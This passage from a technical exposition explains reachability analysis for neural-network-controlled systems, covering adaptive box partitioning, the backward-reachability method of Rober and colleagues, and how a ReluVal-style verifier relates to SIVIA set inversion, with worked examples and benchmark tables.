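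Cutting the starting interval helps, but bringing the final bounds down to ±0.1 takes 110 pieces, or 550 evaluations over five steps. Merging the pieces after every step and cutting the result again takes fewer evaluations. With eight pieces per step, the bounds shrink to 0.625 times their previous width each time and end at ±0.095 after 40 evaluations. A linear bound on the network would make cuts unnecessary here, because the program could then simplify x − 0.5x to 0.5x.

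Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, prove a limit on this growth for their own method in continuous time. The distance between the computed bounds and a true trajectory at time t is at most

e^(ct)·r + ((e^(ct) − 1)/c)·(a·p + b·q),

where r is that distance at the start, p is the error in the network's output bounds and q is the uncertainty in the disturbance. The constants a and b measure how strongly the control and the disturbance affect the motion. If c is positive, the limit grows exponentially. With c = 1, an initial error is multiplied by up to 148 after five time units.

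The rate c describes the computed box, so it can be positive even when the real system settles down. A simpler estimate of c in the same paper adds the controller's largest slope to the growth rate of the system without control, whether the controller pushes the state towards the target or away from it. Interval arithmetic does something similar in the one-neuron example, where it adds 1 and 0.5 to get a growth factor of 1.5, although the true factor is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

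### Cutting boxes along the way

Harapanahalli and colleagues' algorithm cuts boxes during the motion as well as at the start. It follows each box for a fraction of a control step and extrapolates its growth to the end of the step. If the predicted width exceeds a set limit, the algorithm returns to the beginning of the step and halves every side of the box, which gives 2ⁿ pieces for n state variables.

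Computing the network bounds usually takes the most time, so the program can reuse the bounds of a larger box for the smaller pieces cut from it. For a vehicle with four state variables, two levels of cuts give up to 256 pieces. The program can compute network bounds for all of them or only for the 16 pieces from the first level.

They tested the algorithm on a system with two state variables, position and velocity, over five steps. Each row gives the results for the slower, more accurate of the two settings they tried.

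| Method | Time | Area of final set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cuts during the motion | 0.83 s | 0.0075 |
| Same bounds, cuts only at the start | 1.47 s | 0.0090 |
| Uniform grid of 16 boxes, linear programs | 3.15 s | 0.0100 |
| Branch and bound with slope limits | 3.68 s | 0.0120 |
| Greedy simulation-guided cuts, linear programs | 2.16 s | 0.0880 |

Harapanahalli and colleagues report a 33% improvement in accuracy in a quarter of the time. This matches the comparison with the uniform grid, whose final set is 33% larger than theirs, which makes theirs 25% smaller. The second row is a better test of cutting during the motion because it uses the same bounds. Compared with that row, their final set has 17% less area and takes 43% less time to compute.

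The greedy rule from 2020 did much worse here than a uniform grid, so a rule that works well for a single network may not work well for a control loop. The algorithm doesn't depend on CROWN, so users can replace CROWN with newer bounds. For the vehicle, the program advanced the bounds in steps of 0.01 seconds using Euler's method, a simple approximation. A guarantee for the continuous motion would also have to include the error of this approximation.

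Larger problems can need many more boxes. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) considers an encounter between two aircraft and divides the possible starting states into 198,764 boxes, even though both speeds are fixed. The program uses ReluVal to bound the networks' outputs and a separate tool to bound the aircraft's motion.

### Working backward from an obstacle

Suppose a robot is driving towards an obstacle, and its controller steers left from some starting positions and right from others. If a program encloses all the possible later positions in one box, the box covers both routes and the obstacle between them. The program then can't prove that the robot is safe, even if every route avoids the obstacle.

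Splitting the starting region helps only partly, because some piece will usually still contain both positions from which the robot goes left and positions from which it goes right. Since the network is continuous, small enough boxes would in principle work if every route stays a positive distance from the obstacle, but it might take a great many of them.

Rober, Everett and How (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, start from the obstacle instead. They compute the states from which the controller would drive the robot into it. For a linear system, one step back gives

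{x : Ax + Bπ(x) + c lies in T},

where π is the network, T is the obstacle, and A, B and c describe the robot's motion. This is the preimage of T under one step of the controlled system, so the problem is set inversion again.

A program can't simply run the network backward. If relu(z) is 0, for example, z could be any number up to 0. Rober and colleagues avoid this problem in three steps:

1. Ignore the network and find a box containing every state from which some permitted control leads into T.
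2. Compute linear bounds on the network's output over this box, or over smaller boxes cut from it.
3. Find the smallest and largest value of each state variable for which some control between the linear bounds leads into T.

The first and last steps use linear programs. For the one-neuron controller with an unsafe set T = [1.5, 2] and controls limited to [−4, 4], the first step gives [−2.5, 6]. The network is exactly −0.5x over this interval, so 0.5x must lie in [1.5, 2] and the preimage is [3, 4]. The preimage of [3, 4] is [6, 8]. A robot that starts in [−1, 1] therefore can't enter T in its first two steps.

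In SIVIA's terms, the first step provides the root box, and the last step is a contractor if the linear programs also keep each state within its own box. The result is an outer approximation, which is appropriate when the target set is an obstacle to avoid. If the target is a goal to reach, an inner approximation is needed, and every control between the linear bounds must lead to the goal from each state in it.

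In the main example, the robot starts directly in front of the obstacle. The forward method from *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) took 0.5 seconds and couldn't prove the robot safe. The backward method took 2.35 seconds and proved the robot safe for nine steps. It cut the first box into 16 pieces at every step, so the last step alone required 2 × 2 × 16 × 9 = 576 linear programs. If the number of pieces is fixed, this number grows only in proportion to the number of state variables, but a uniform grid needs more pieces for each extra variable.

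Errors accumulate in this direction too, because the program encloses each preimage in a box before it computes the next one. For the position-and-velocity system, the final box had about 23 times the area of the smallest box around the true set. Rober and colleagues then added a second pass, which requires each state to pass through all the later sets and satisfy the network's bounds along the way. This reduced the ratio to about 3.7 and increased the computation time from 1.3 to 3.4 seconds.

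Two later papers addressed the method's main limitations. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) covers both linear and nonlinear systems, and *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) looks for better ways to choose the pieces. INVPROP and PREMAP can also compute backward reachable sets.

### When a verifier is SIVIA with an early exit

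Xiang and colleagues' verifier is almost SIVIA. If Y is the set of safe outputs, an output box that doesn't overlap the unsafe region lies inside Y, so their safety test is SIVIA's inside test. The rest of the program differs in three ways:

| What the verifier does | What a full paving requires |
| --- | --- |
| discards a box that passes the test | put it on the inside list |
| has no test for boxes that contain only violations | add SIVIA's outside test and store these boxes |
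| returns "Uncertain" at the first failing box of width ε or less | store the box as undecided and continue |

If the verifier and SIVIA use the same bounds, cuts and tolerance, the verifier returns "Safe" exactly when SIVIA would put the whole region on the inside list. If every box eventually passes, the two programs build the same tree. If SIVIA puts a box on the outside list, no part of that box can pass the verifier's test, so the verifier keeps cutting it until the pieces reach the tolerance, then returns "Uncertain".

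Suppose we ask whether the two-neuron network satisfies y ≥ 1 on the whole square, with ε = 1/1024, and the program always takes the lower half first. After four cuts it reaches [0, 0.25] × [0, 0.25], where the bounds on y are [0, 0.75]. SIVIA puts this box on the outside list because the requirement fails throughout it. The verifier instead makes 16 more cuts towards the corner and then returns "Uncertain".

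ReluVal avoids this by also evaluating the network at the midpoint of each box. After cutting x₁ once, it tries the point (0.25, 0.5), gets 0.75, reports a violation and stops.

ReluVal also has a mode that keeps splitting the input region and labels the smaller pieces, which comes close to a full paving. In one test, Wang and colleagues fixed four of a collision-avoidance network's five inputs and let the fifth, the distance between the aircraft, range from 400 to 10,000. ReluVal divided this range into 262,144 pieces. It proved that 163,915 of them, covering distances up to about 6,402, were safe, and found a violation in nearly all the others.

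However, a piece with one violation may also contain safe inputs, so it can't go on SIVIA's outside list. Without an outside test, the program can't reject a large interval in one step. If the bounds were exact and every distance above 6,402 were a violation, SIVIA would need only about 37 tests to locate the boundary to the same precision, because it would cut only one interval at each of the 18 levels.

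If the verifier proves the requirement, a full paving adds nothing, because the whole region satisfies it. Storing the output bounds can still be useful if the requirement might change. In the proof that y ≤ 2.6, the two strips have bounds [0, 2.5] and [0.5, 2.5], which also prove y ≤ 2.5. For y ≥ 1, these bounds leave both strips undecided, and SIVIA would have to split them further.
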